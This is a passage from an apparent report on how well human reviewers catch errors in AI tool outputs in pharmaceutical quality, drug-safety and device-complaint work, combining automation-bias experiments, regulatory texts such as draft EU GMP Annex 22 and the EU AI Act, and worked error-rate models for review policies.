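| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 junior residents | Cancer risk estimate | 45.3% | 77.3% (sensible estimate) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 senior residents | Cancer risk estimate | 89.3% | 90.7% (sensible estimate) |
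| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists | Objected to a correctly filled bottle | 81.2–86.2% | 94.6% (no AI) |
| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists | Passed a misfilled bottle | 76.7–83.3% | 81.2% (no AI) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Suggested grade | 19.8–45.5% | 79.7–82.3% (right suggestion) |
| Eye-tracking study | 10 NHS readers | Did not mark a cancer | 39% | 71% (no AI) |
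| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Warned about a safe medicine | 35.7% | 92.6% (no alerts) |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Did not warn about an unsafe medicine | 22.2% | 50.9% (no alerts) |

Results range from about 20 to nearly 90 per cent, so a firm cannot rely on a general rate at which reviewers catch AI errors. The pharmacists may have done well because they could compare the bottle directly with the reference picture next to it. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI helps more in some medical tasks than in others. A doctor can easily check a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it.

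The evidence is mixed on whether people follow wrong advice more often when a task is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. Yet Lyell and colleagues found no effect when they lengthened the scenarios from six pieces of information to seventeen, or when they interrupted the students mid-task. Perhaps these changes made the task harder without making the advice harder to check. A longer scenario gives the student more to read, but looking up one medicine in the reference takes about as long as before.

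Differences in task knowledge probably explain some of the spread too. Juniors did worse than seniors in both breast-imaging experiments, and students lost more than the group as a whole in the radiography study. In a company, this would make pairing a new reviewer with a mature tool riskier than it looks, because the tool's good record doesn't show whether the reviewer could spot its next mistake.

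### Rejecting right advice

People in these experiments also rejected correct advice. The students in Lyell and colleagues overrode correct alerts and prescribed the unsafe medicine in 8.3 per cent of scenarios. When the tool correctly flagged a misfilled bottle, the pharmacists in Lester and colleagues still accepted the bottle 8.2 per cent of the time with the plain version and 3.9 per cent with the version that displayed its certainty. The junior residents graded only 44 per cent of the cancers correctly even when shown a sensible estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues attributed this partly to a lack of skill, so a reviewer can reject a right answer without distrusting the tool.

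In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians who had the model missed much of the benefit it could have given them. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may have written poor prompts, but they did not measure either.

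False alarms may contribute to people dismissing correct warnings. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, had 50 US pharmacists check filled bottles and rate their trust in an AI tool after each one. When the tool wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell most if it was disputing the pharmacist's earlier, correct decision to accept the bottle. The ratings measure trust, not reliance, so they do not show whether the pharmacists later dismissed correct warnings.

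Even a low rate of false overrides, in which reviewers reject correct AI outputs, can produce many errors because most of a good tool's outputs are right. With the version of the pharmacy tool that displayed its certainty, pharmacists rejected 5.9 per cent of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved. If reviewers applied the same rate to 1,000 outputs from a tool that is right 98.5 per cent of the time, they would override about 58 right answers, although the tool had made only 15 mistakes. In a pharmacy, a false override leads to a second look at a good bottle, and the pharmacists rejected nearly as many good bottles without any AI. In drug safety, it could mean that a reviewer has changed a serious case to non-serious.

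### Why rare errors can be harder to catch

Most of these experiments had a high rate of planted errors because, if the tool is nearly always right, participants have to review hundreds of cases before the researchers have enough errors to analyse. The pharmacy model identified 98.46 per cent of pictures correctly, but Lester and colleagues chose the pictures so that its accuracy dropped to 79 per cent. Their pharmacists saw a wrong identification for about one in five bottles, compared with about one in 65 at the model's original accuracy.

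Research on visual search gives a reason to expect worse performance at the lower rate. In a typical experiment, people look for a target among other objects on a screen and say whether it is there. Jeremy Wolfe and others found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low prevalence effect. Rich and colleagues (2008) found more than one cause. In difficult searches people seemed to give up too early, while in easy ones they seemed to make a mistake in responding, as one might after pressing "no" many times in a row.

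People who review AI outputs are looking for wrong ones, which become rarer as the tool improves. A drug-safety reviewer who has confirmed 300 correct proposals has reasonably learned that checking the source document closely almost never changes the result, and may stop reading once the answer seems clear.

A better tool's remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Kim and colleagues found that in 93 per cent of its errors, their pharmacy model had confused the medicine with another of the same colour and shape. It never confused two medicines that differed in both, such as a blue capsule and a round white tablet. A pharmacist would notice that mistake at once. The errors left for the pharmacist to catch are largely ones that people also find hard to spot.

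A more accurate tool can still be the better choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, using invented catch rates, that two tools each produce 1,000 outputs. The first is wrong 200 times and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 40 get through. The second is wrong 15 times and its reviewers catch only 40 per cent, so nine get through. The firm is much better off with the second tool, but its reviewers now correct six errors where they used to correct 160. If the firm justified the tool by citing human review, that review is now far weaker than when the firm first tested it.

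None of the experiments in the table varied the tool's error rate to see whether reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors when errors were rarer. The low prevalence effect comes from a simpler task, and it remains a plausible prediction for the review of AI outputs. It fits visual inspection best, because an inspector is also searching for something rare, such as a particle or crack. It is more speculative for someone reading a hospital letter.

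### Whether this applies to quality and safety staff

There is little direct evidence on this question. In drug safety, *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* is a protocol for a review of AI used to judge whether a drug caused a reaction, and does not test the people who check those judgements. Evidence is also limited in ultrasound. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) uses findings from other kinds of imaging only where ultrasound has none of its own, and labels them as extrapolated. A firm that quotes the mammography figures in a risk assessment should label them the same way.

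Even within medicine, the evidence of harm is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Sánchez classes the mammography, eye-tracking and AI-literacy results as "signals", meaning findings from single studies or limited designs that still need confirmation.

People in the experiments were probably more careless than they would be at work. The radiologists in the mammography study, for example, knew that no patient depended on their answers. A reviewer in a quality unit signs their name, follows a written procedure and may have to explain the decision to an inspector. Many reviewers have also spent years looking for discrepancies in other people's records, which is closer to the skill required than medical training is. This accountability and experience probably help, but no experiment here measured their effect.

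Other features would have made participants more careful. They knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and the students believed the prescribing system was still in development. A company reviewer, by contrast, uses a tool that the firm has validated and paid for, and that management wants used. The physicians in Pakistan also had more time, with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about three times as long as a reviewer who has to confirm 120 proposals in a working day.

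The difference in duration may matter most. The pharmacists in Lester and colleagues took about an hour to finish, too little time to form the habits of someone who has used the same tool for months. Those in Kim and colleagues also learned after every bottle whether they and the AI had been right. Earlier research on automation found that trust tends to rise after a tool succeeds and fall faster after it fails. But people have to know about a failure for it to lower their trust. A drug-safety reviewer who accepts a wrong "non-serious" classification usually doesn't find out, and so counts the case as another success.

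*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study from routine care of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting. A quarter is far below the rates for mammograms or false prescribing alerts, but it is still a large share for qualified people who had the tracing available and a patient to treat.

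The experiments fit some jobs better than others. Inspecting vials is close to the pharmacists' task, except that the inspector is looking for an unknown defect and has no reference picture to settle the matter. The prescribing experiment is a better guide for a reviewer deciding whether a case is serious, because the answer is usually somewhere in the text and the reviewer can miss it if the tool doesn't flag it. A medical assessor judging whether the drug caused the reaction is in much the same position as the physicians in Pakistan. None of these studies closely matches the hardest judgements in the other two departments, which are whether the explanation for a deviation is sound and whether a malfunction would cause harm if it happened again.

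## What regulators require of the person who reviews

Regulators have written about reviewing AI outputs without waiting for studies of quality and safety staff, but little of this writing is binding yet. Most of the binding rules are older ones that make firms responsible for their decisions and require competent staff, but barely mention AI.

A binding rule normally uses "shall" or "must", while guidance uses "should". Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that EU manufacturing requirements for veterinary medicines that used to appear in guidance have been directly applicable law since 16 July 2026. For human medicines, the detailed GMP guidelines and their annexes are still guidance. Under EU law, manufacturers and inspectors must take them into account, so a firm that departs from them can expect to have to justify it at an inspection.

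The main texts stood as follows in early November 2026.

| Text | Work it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US drug GMP regulations | Making medicines for the US market | Binding |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | AI models in medicine manufacturing | Draft; guidance once final |
| CIOMS Working Group XIV report | Drug safety | Advisory |
| EMA and FDA principles | Medicines, from development to safety monitoring | Advisory |
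| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including many AI medical devices | Binding law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff of any firm that supplies or uses AI | Applied from February 2025; the Commission later proposed softening it |
| FDA quality management system regulation | Making devices and handling complaints | Binding since 2 February 2026 |

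### What already binds drug manufacturers

The US rules give the quality unit its power of approval and also require its staff to be qualified. Drapeau points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that 21 CFR 211.25 has long required education, training and experience suited to a person's assigned functions.

Another section, 21 CFR 211.68, requires manufacturers to check the input and output of their computer systems for accuracy. How often and how thoroughly they check depends on how complex and reliable the system is. The FDA wrote this long before factories used machine learning, but it seems to cover an AI tool that fills in batch records. European regulators have now applied much the same idea to AI, requiring people to check more when the firm knows less about a system's reliability.

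In the EU, a named expert called the qualified person must certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. None of the rules described in this section gives firms a way to check whether that person, or a later reviewer, would notice a wrong AI output.

### Draft Annex 22 and generative AI

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025 that would add an annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, worked on the text with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

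The draft covers models that learned their function from data and that firms use in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). For example, a frozen model that inspects vials qualifies. The draft excludes models that retrain themselves every night and advises against using them for critical work.

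The same advice applies to generative AI and large language models. Firms may use them only in non-critical work, where qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose. Oddly, this means a person must take responsibility for a chatbot's draft of a training slide, while a well-tested inspection model may sort vials without anyone checking its individual decisions. In critical work, the drafters rely first on testing the model. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* accordingly summarises the annex as providing for human review "when necessary".

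Drapeau, who has worked in sterile manufacturing, explains why language models fit this approach badly. A firm that buys access to one usually cannot inspect its training data, so it cannot show that the test cases were new to the model. The vendor may change the model without the firm noticing. A language model can also state something false as fluently as something true, without any reliable signal that it is unsure. The last problem matters most to the reviewer, because the draft suggests that a model should mark doubtful cases as "undecided" to direct the reviewer to them.

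The European draft doesn't list critical applications, so firms could disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a specification is critical while it is only a draft that a quality manager will read. The FDA's letter to Purolea allowed for AI-written specifications as long as the quality unit clears them. The European draft might not allow a firm to use a language model to write them at all.

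### When review takes the place of testing

Two clauses deal with the reviewer, whom the draft calls the operator. Under clause 3.3, the description of a model's intended use should state the operator's responsibilities, and the firm should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 calls for records of the review. Every output may have to be reviewed or tested according to a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

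Both clauses apply where a model provides input to a human decision and where "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The draft does not define "diminished", but it implies that a firm may test the model less thoroughly if a person checks its outputs, and must then be able to show that the person does so consistently.

Readers can easily miss the condition. ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a summary by a pharmaceutical-industry training organisation, paraphrases both clauses without it, as though they applied to every model that informs a human decision. A firm that follows this broader reading does more than the draft requires, which is probably wise, but if it reads only the summary, it may not realise that it could reduce the burden on its reviewers by testing the model properly.

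The fewer cases a firm tests a tool on, the more its reviewers may have to make up for. Suppose a firm tests a tool that classifies deviations on 500 known cases and finds no errors. A standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases, lets it be about 95 per cent confident that the tool's error rate is no higher than 0.6 per cent, or 6 errors in 1,000 outputs. A second firm tests the same tool on only 50 cases and also finds no errors. It can rule out only rates above 6 per cent, or 60 errors in 1,000. To be sure of bringing that down to the first firm's 6, its reviewers would have to catch 54 of the 60 errors, or 90 per cent. In the experiments on doctors, pharmacists and students, only the best groups came close to that rate.

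The second firm might have reviewers that good, and clause 3.3 is there to make it find out.

Visual inspection is one example of how to monitor a manual process. Under Annex 1 of the same guidelines, which covers sterile medicines, people who inspect containers by eye should requalify at least once a year on sample sets, under conditions that account for fatigue and line speed. Quality departments have much less experience testing the people who approve deviation reports. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published by Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari says that most teams he has worked with know far more about testing software than about proving that a person reviews consistently.

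Bhandari also describes a case in which reviewing every output was not enough. A European client had a tool that read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk rating, and the quality team approved each proposal. A periodic review showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one packaging site as medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it gave a lower rating when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared several months of results.

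This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, with no figures, but it is valuable because it concerns quality staff at work, whom the experiments left out. The team had been reviewing every output, which is the most that clause 10.5 of the draft describes. Clauses 3.2 and 10.4 would have helped more. Clause 3.2 lists geographical site among the subgroups that a firm may need to test separately, and clause 10.4 calls for regular checks that the incoming data still match the data the firm tested the model on.

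The condition in clauses 3.3 and 10.5 also means that neither clause requires a firm to monitor a reviewer it keeps as an extra safeguard if it has fully tested its model. Yet the low prevalence effect may make that reviewer less reliable as the model improves. The lack of monitoring does little harm if the firm's safety case relies on the testing alone, but it matters if the firm also tells inspectors that a person will catch whatever the model gets wrong.

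### No worse than the process replaced

Under Clause 4.3, the model's acceptance criteria, the results it must reach in testing, should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 92 of 100 defective vials in a test set, the model should have to find at least 92.

The firm therefore has to measure its staff's error rate before it installs the model. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this for the process they want to automate. He gives no data, but the claim is easy to believe for judgements such as classifying a deviation, where colleagues may disagree about the right answer. A firm that has already switched to the model may struggle to reconstruct the old error rate.

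The test in clause 4.3 compares the model alone with the old process and doesn't measure how well the model and the reviewer do together. A model could pass it and still make reviewers less watchful, as the AI marks seem to have done to the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study.

### Where the draft stands

The consultation on Annex 22 closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. Industry associations at the meeting asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications within a robust, risk-based framework.

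The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In the announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency said it was still considering the results of the consultation and asked experts which guardrails could control generative AI and what evidence would show that they work. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group had to decide whether the text should focus on how a model affects patients and products, and how firms can reduce the risk, rather than on whether the model is deterministic.

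The timetable has slipped since February. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. No final text had appeared when Bhandari's article came out on 4 November 2026.

Drapeau expects the exclusion of generative AI to soften, but says he is inferring this from the agency's past behavior. The exclusion is still the only position the regulators have published, so a firm planning to use a language model in critical work for the European market would be taking a risk by assuming they will drop it. If they do drop it, reviewers will matter more, because language models are difficult to test in the way the draft requires, and clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply where testing is weak.

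### Advice for drug-safety staff

Drug safety has no equivalent of Annex 22. EU companies must already employ enough qualified and trained people for pharmacovigilance, and the reporting deadlines apply whether or not a firm uses AI. The fullest advice on reviewing AI outputs is in the December 2025 report of Working Group XIV of CIOMS, which has no power to make rules.

Chapter 4 of the report, on human oversight, mainly advises matching the amount of oversight to the risk. A firm that wants a system to act without human involvement should assess the risk. For example, a tool that suggests a standard code for a drug's name might need less oversight than one that decides whether a case is serious, because a wrong code is easier to correct than a missed 15-day deadline.

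The CIOMS chapter also warns about automation bias and how hard it is for people to catch rare errors. This is its main difference from draft Annex 22, which lets a firm make up for weak testing with human review. CIOMS cautions that the review may also be weak, particularly when the tool is good. Its report does not exclude language models, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

The EMA has called the CIOMS report an important foundation for future regulatory guidance. It is preparing that guidance as questions and answers so that it can add new cases over time. Regulators and companies answered a survey on what the guidance should cover, and human oversight ranked first in the early results. Public consultation should begin in spring 2027, according to EMA (2026).

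In February, regulators told the industry that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because much depends on context and because companies carry the ultimate responsibility. Someone who sets up a review of case reports therefore has to decide how much checking is enough and be ready to defend that decision to an inspector.

### The EMA and FDA principles

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice for medicines, covering a drug's whole life cycle, including manufacturing and safety monitoring. *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish legal news article from Infor.pl, stresses that they are a framework and not binding law. The FDA's announcement, reprinted by EIN Presswire as *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, calls them principles that industry "can consider".

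Most of the principles are too general to be much use to a reviewer. The first calls for AI that is "human-centric by design", and others recommend a clear context of use, expertise from several disciplines and management throughout the system's life. The eighth, on assessing performance, is more useful because it recommends evaluating the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. A firm that followed it would test the reviewer and the tool together, which clause 4.3 of the draft annex does not require.

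### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act is binding law in every EU country. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

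These duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Software that helps a radiologist find tumours would normally qualify. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, but it does not include batch review, case reports or device complaints. A tool that sorts complaints about an AI-based scanner is therefore not high-risk just because the scanner is.

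Firms could overlook the entry on that list for AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a firm used AI to score how carefully its reviewers work, perhaps to satisfy clause 3.3 of the draft annex, the scoring system might be high-risk even though the tool under review is not.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely, to any organisation that supplies or uses AI at any level of risk. In its original form, it required these organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. That includes a reviewer who confirms an in-house tool's proposals. The duty took effect in February 2025, and the EMA has since introduced training to help Europe's medicines regulators comply with it themselves.

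In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

In its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission proposed to replace the employer's duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Firms should therefore check the wording of the amended Act before relying on older summaries of Article 4. Regulators were still working out what the final Omnibus would mean for medicines regulation in June 2026, when the Commission's staff agreed to analyse the question.

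### Device complaints under the FDA's quality rule

On 2 February 2026 the FDA's quality management system regulation replaced its earlier quality rules for medical-device manufacturers. Most of the regulation's content comes from ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers, which the FDA has made binding by reference. The regulation does not mention AI, but three of the standard's requirements are directly relevant to an AI tool that handles complaints.

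A manufacturer must validate the software it uses in its quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. Validation effort should be proportionate to the risk. This requirement applies to a complaint tool even if no patient comes into contact with it. A vendor's update to the underlying model would probably count as a change, so the manufacturer needs to know when one happens.

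Staff whose work affects product quality must also be competent, and the firm has to check whether their training was effective. An attendance list from a course on AI would not show that it was. The firm also needs procedures for receiving and investigating complaints and for deciding which ones to report to the authorities. If it does not investigate a complaint, it must document its reasons.

A separate FDA regulation, 21 CFR 803.20, is more specific about who should judge. A manufacturer need not report an event if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to conclude, reasonably, that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm, or that a malfunction would be unlikely to do so if it recurred. The regulation gives physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples of qualified people. Strictly, it sets a standard for the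 information and does not require such a person to read every file. But a firm that closes a complaint because its software proposed "not reportable" would find it hard to show that it met the standard, especially if the reviewer was a clerk with no relevant training.

The new regulation also gives FDA inspectors access to internal audit reports and management reviews, which the old rules largely shielded. If a firm audits its complaint tool and finds that reviewers are confirming wrong proposals, an inspector may read that finding. This might discourage some managers from auditing, but a firm that never checked would have little evidence to give an inspector who asks how it knows that the review works.

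### The objection that people cannot do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in public administration. He concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security and helping to justify faulty systems. They also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system and the vendors who built it to the employee who used it. Green recommends that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

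Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter make a related argument about medicine in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024). Hospitals often rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, but people are poor at staying alert for rare faults in a system that usually works. Neither paper studied quality or safety staff, but a drug-safety reviewer who confirms AI proposals all day is in the position they describe.

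Regulators could reply that their newer texts allow for lapses in the reviewer's vigilance. Clause 3.3 of the draft annex treats the reviewer as a part of the process that can fail and that the firm must monitor. The AI Act names automation bias, CIOMS warns about rare errors, and the EMA and FDA recommend testing people and AI together. The exclusion of language models from critical manufacturing goes further, since no amount of human checking would make such a use acceptable. A regulator might add that removing the reviewer would not help, because somebody has to answer for the decision and an imperfect check can still stop some errors.

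This reply is convincing for the draft annex, provided that the final version keeps clause 3.3 and firms measure whether reviewers catch errors. Otherwise, a firm could satisfy the wording with training records and signatures. The reply is weaker for the other texts. Article 14 requires a design that lets people remain aware of automation bias, but the medical students in the prescribing experiment showed that being aware of a bias does not stop it. None of these texts meets Green's main demand, because none sets a minimum catch rate or requires a firm to show that a reviewer notices wrong outputs before it relies on that reviewer.

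The EMA appears to recognise the problem. Before its workshop, it asked experts whether human oversight would be sufficient once guardrails are in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

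## Deciding which outputs a person checks, and how closely

No regulator has set a fixed amount of checking, so each firm has to decide which AI outputs a person checks before they take effect. Checking everything may not be the safest choice, because a reviewer who confirms thousands of correct proposals may stop reading closely, and some of the changes they make will be wrong. A firm can decide by asking how much harm an error would do if no one caught it, how often the tool errs, whether the reviewer could detect the error from the material in front of them, and whether a later step would catch it.

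### Harm, likelihood, detection and later checks

The firm considers potential harm first because it can judge this before it has any data on the tool. CIOMS gives the example of software that searches a very large database for duplicate reports and will miss some, with little or no effect on patients. The FDA's method for assessing AI models that support regulatory decisions, which CIOMS also describes, rates the consequence of a wrong decision separately from the model's influence. Influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, so a tool that decides a case alone is riskier than the same tool used alongside a nurse's own assessment.

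The tool's error rate in real work is hard to establish from a test set, because test sets often contain far more of the rare cases. For example, a hypothetical tool might find 90 per cent of reports of liver injury and wrongly flag 5 per cent of other reports. About 95 per cent of its flags would be right on a test set where half the reports concern liver injury, but just under half would be right in a real queue where only 5 per cent do.

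A vendor may also quote an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases that a tool finds with the share of its flags that are right. CIOMS notes that this score gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms, which are rarely equally harmful in drug safety. Before human review begins, firms can often adjust a tool's threshold so that it misses fewer serious cases, the more harmful error, but raises more false alarms.

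Which errors a reviewer can catch depends on what they can see. A reviewer needs the hospital letter to notice that the tool overlooked an admission, and spending longer on the tool's summary alone won't help. Other errors don't show up in any single file. The wrong risk ratings at Bhandari's client were discovered only when someone compared several months of results, so spending more time on each rating would probably have helped little.

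A later step can catch an error only if the people doing it have the source material and a reason to check the point in question. It may also protect against only one kind of error. For example, a medical assessor will probably notice a case wrongly marked serious, but may never closely read one wrongly marked non-serious.

An AI-drafted procedure needs close review for four reasons. A mistake in it can affect every batch, and the firm often doesn't know the tool's error rate. The reviewer can spot an omission only if they know what the document should contain, and the next person to examine the procedure may be an inspector.

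### Five stages of autonomy

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) publishes guidance on computerised systems under the name GAMP. Its 2025 guide on AI distinguishes five stages of autonomy, which Stockton and colleagues describe with examples.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs alongside the process without influencing decisions | Decide as before | A trial run of a new tool |
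| 2 | Supports a decision | Actively decide on every output | Case intake; complaint triage |
| 3 | Carries out a step | Control and correct it | AI-drafted validation documents and procedures |
| 4 | Carries out a step and controls itself | Step in when it signals that an input or output is out of range | Automated visual inspection |
| 5 | Carries out a step, then controls and corrects itself | No routine part in the step | None of the examples here |

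Stockton and colleagues assign stages to case intake, visual inspection and validation documents. They don't discuss the other two tasks, so those placements are inferences. Complaint triage resembles case intake, and belongs at stage 2 as long as someone confirms each proposed category. If the tool closed "not reportable" complaints by itself and passed only the doubtful ones to a person, it would be at stage 4, and the firm would have to defend not reporting complaints that no person had reviewed.

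AI-drafted procedures belong at stage 2 in practice, although their resemblance to validation documents suggests stage 3. US law requires the quality unit to approve every procedure, so a person must make an active decision on each one. Batch release and deviation management also belong at stage 2. In both, the AI commonly makes recommendations and people make the final decision, according to *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in monitoring manufacturing processes.

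Stockton and colleagues suggest that case intake might move up to stage 3 or even 4 for recurring kinds of case, once the firm has shown that extraction is reliable and consistent. They also caution that when reviewers change fewer outputs, either the tool has improved or reviewers are missing its errors. A falling override rate is therefore a poor reason to give a tool more autonomy.

In Stage 1, the tool runs in parallel while staff decide without seeing its output. Besides running technical trials, the firm can use this stage to measure how often the tool and its staff err, by comparing both sets of decisions with carefully established correct answers. The staff's unaided error rate is much harder to measure once they have worked with the tool's proposals for a year.

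### Counting the errors that remain

With those measurements, a firm can estimate what a review would achieve. Let *N* be the number of outputs, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false-override rate. If a person reviews every output, the number of errors afterwards is:

errors remaining = *N* × [*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

The first part of the formula counts the tool's errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors that reviewers introduce. The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that changing a wrong one makes it right, as in a choice between "serious" and "non-serious".

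In the case-report example, suppose the tool classifies 10,000 cases and gets 2 per cent wrong (all figures here are invented). Without review, 200 errors remain. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors leave 20, and reviewers who catch 50 per cent leave 100. If each group also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs, it adds 98 errors, bringing the totals to 118 and 198. The second group's review of all 10,000 cases then reduces the number of errors by only two, from 200 to 198.

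Review lowers the total number of errors only if *c* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*, which here is 49 per cent. This threshold rises as the tool improves. If the tool is wrong in only 0.5 per cent of 10,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who caught all 50 but wrongly overrode 1 per cent of the 9,950 correct outputs would leave about 100 errors. A false-override rate of 1 per cent may also be optimistic. The pharmacists who checked filled bottles wrongly rejected 5.9 per cent of the good ones that the AI had approved, even with the better version of the tool.

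These totals give all errors equal weight, although a missed serious case usually matters more than a needless escalation. The next person to read an escalated case can downgrade it, but the company handles a missed serious case as routine, so there may be no second reader to correct the error.

Splitting the errors by type can change which policy looks best. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 cases are serious, and that the tool's 200 errors are 100 missed serious cases and 100 needless escalations. Reviewers again catch half the errors and wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct outputs. In the last column, the firm counts a missed serious case as ten times as bad as a needless escalation.

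| Who reviews what | Serious cases missed | Needless escalations | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Reviewers check every proposal | 79 | 119 | 198 | 909 |
| Reviewers check only "non-serious" proposals | 50 | 169 | 219 | 669 |

Checking only the "non-serious" proposals produces the most errors but the fewest missed serious cases. Reviewers who never see the "serious" proposals can't wrongly downgrade them, which is why 50 serious cases are missed instead of 79. They also have 3,000 fewer cases to read. With these numbers, this policy is the best choice for any firm that considers a missed serious case at least twice as bad as a needless escalation. It would be a poor choice if the extra escalations overwhelmed the medical assessors, who might then start to skim.

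### When people and AI do worse together than apart

There is some experimental evidence that a reviewer can make a good tool's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

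People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which participants chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does between "reportable" and "not reportable". In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the combination seemed to do slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

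The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the AI was more accurate than the people, adding people lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). When the people were more accurate, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). One of the studies shows this with the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
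| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the breast-scan experiment, in which senior residents ignored wrong risk estimates and junior residents followed them.

The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated it for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Excluding the outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

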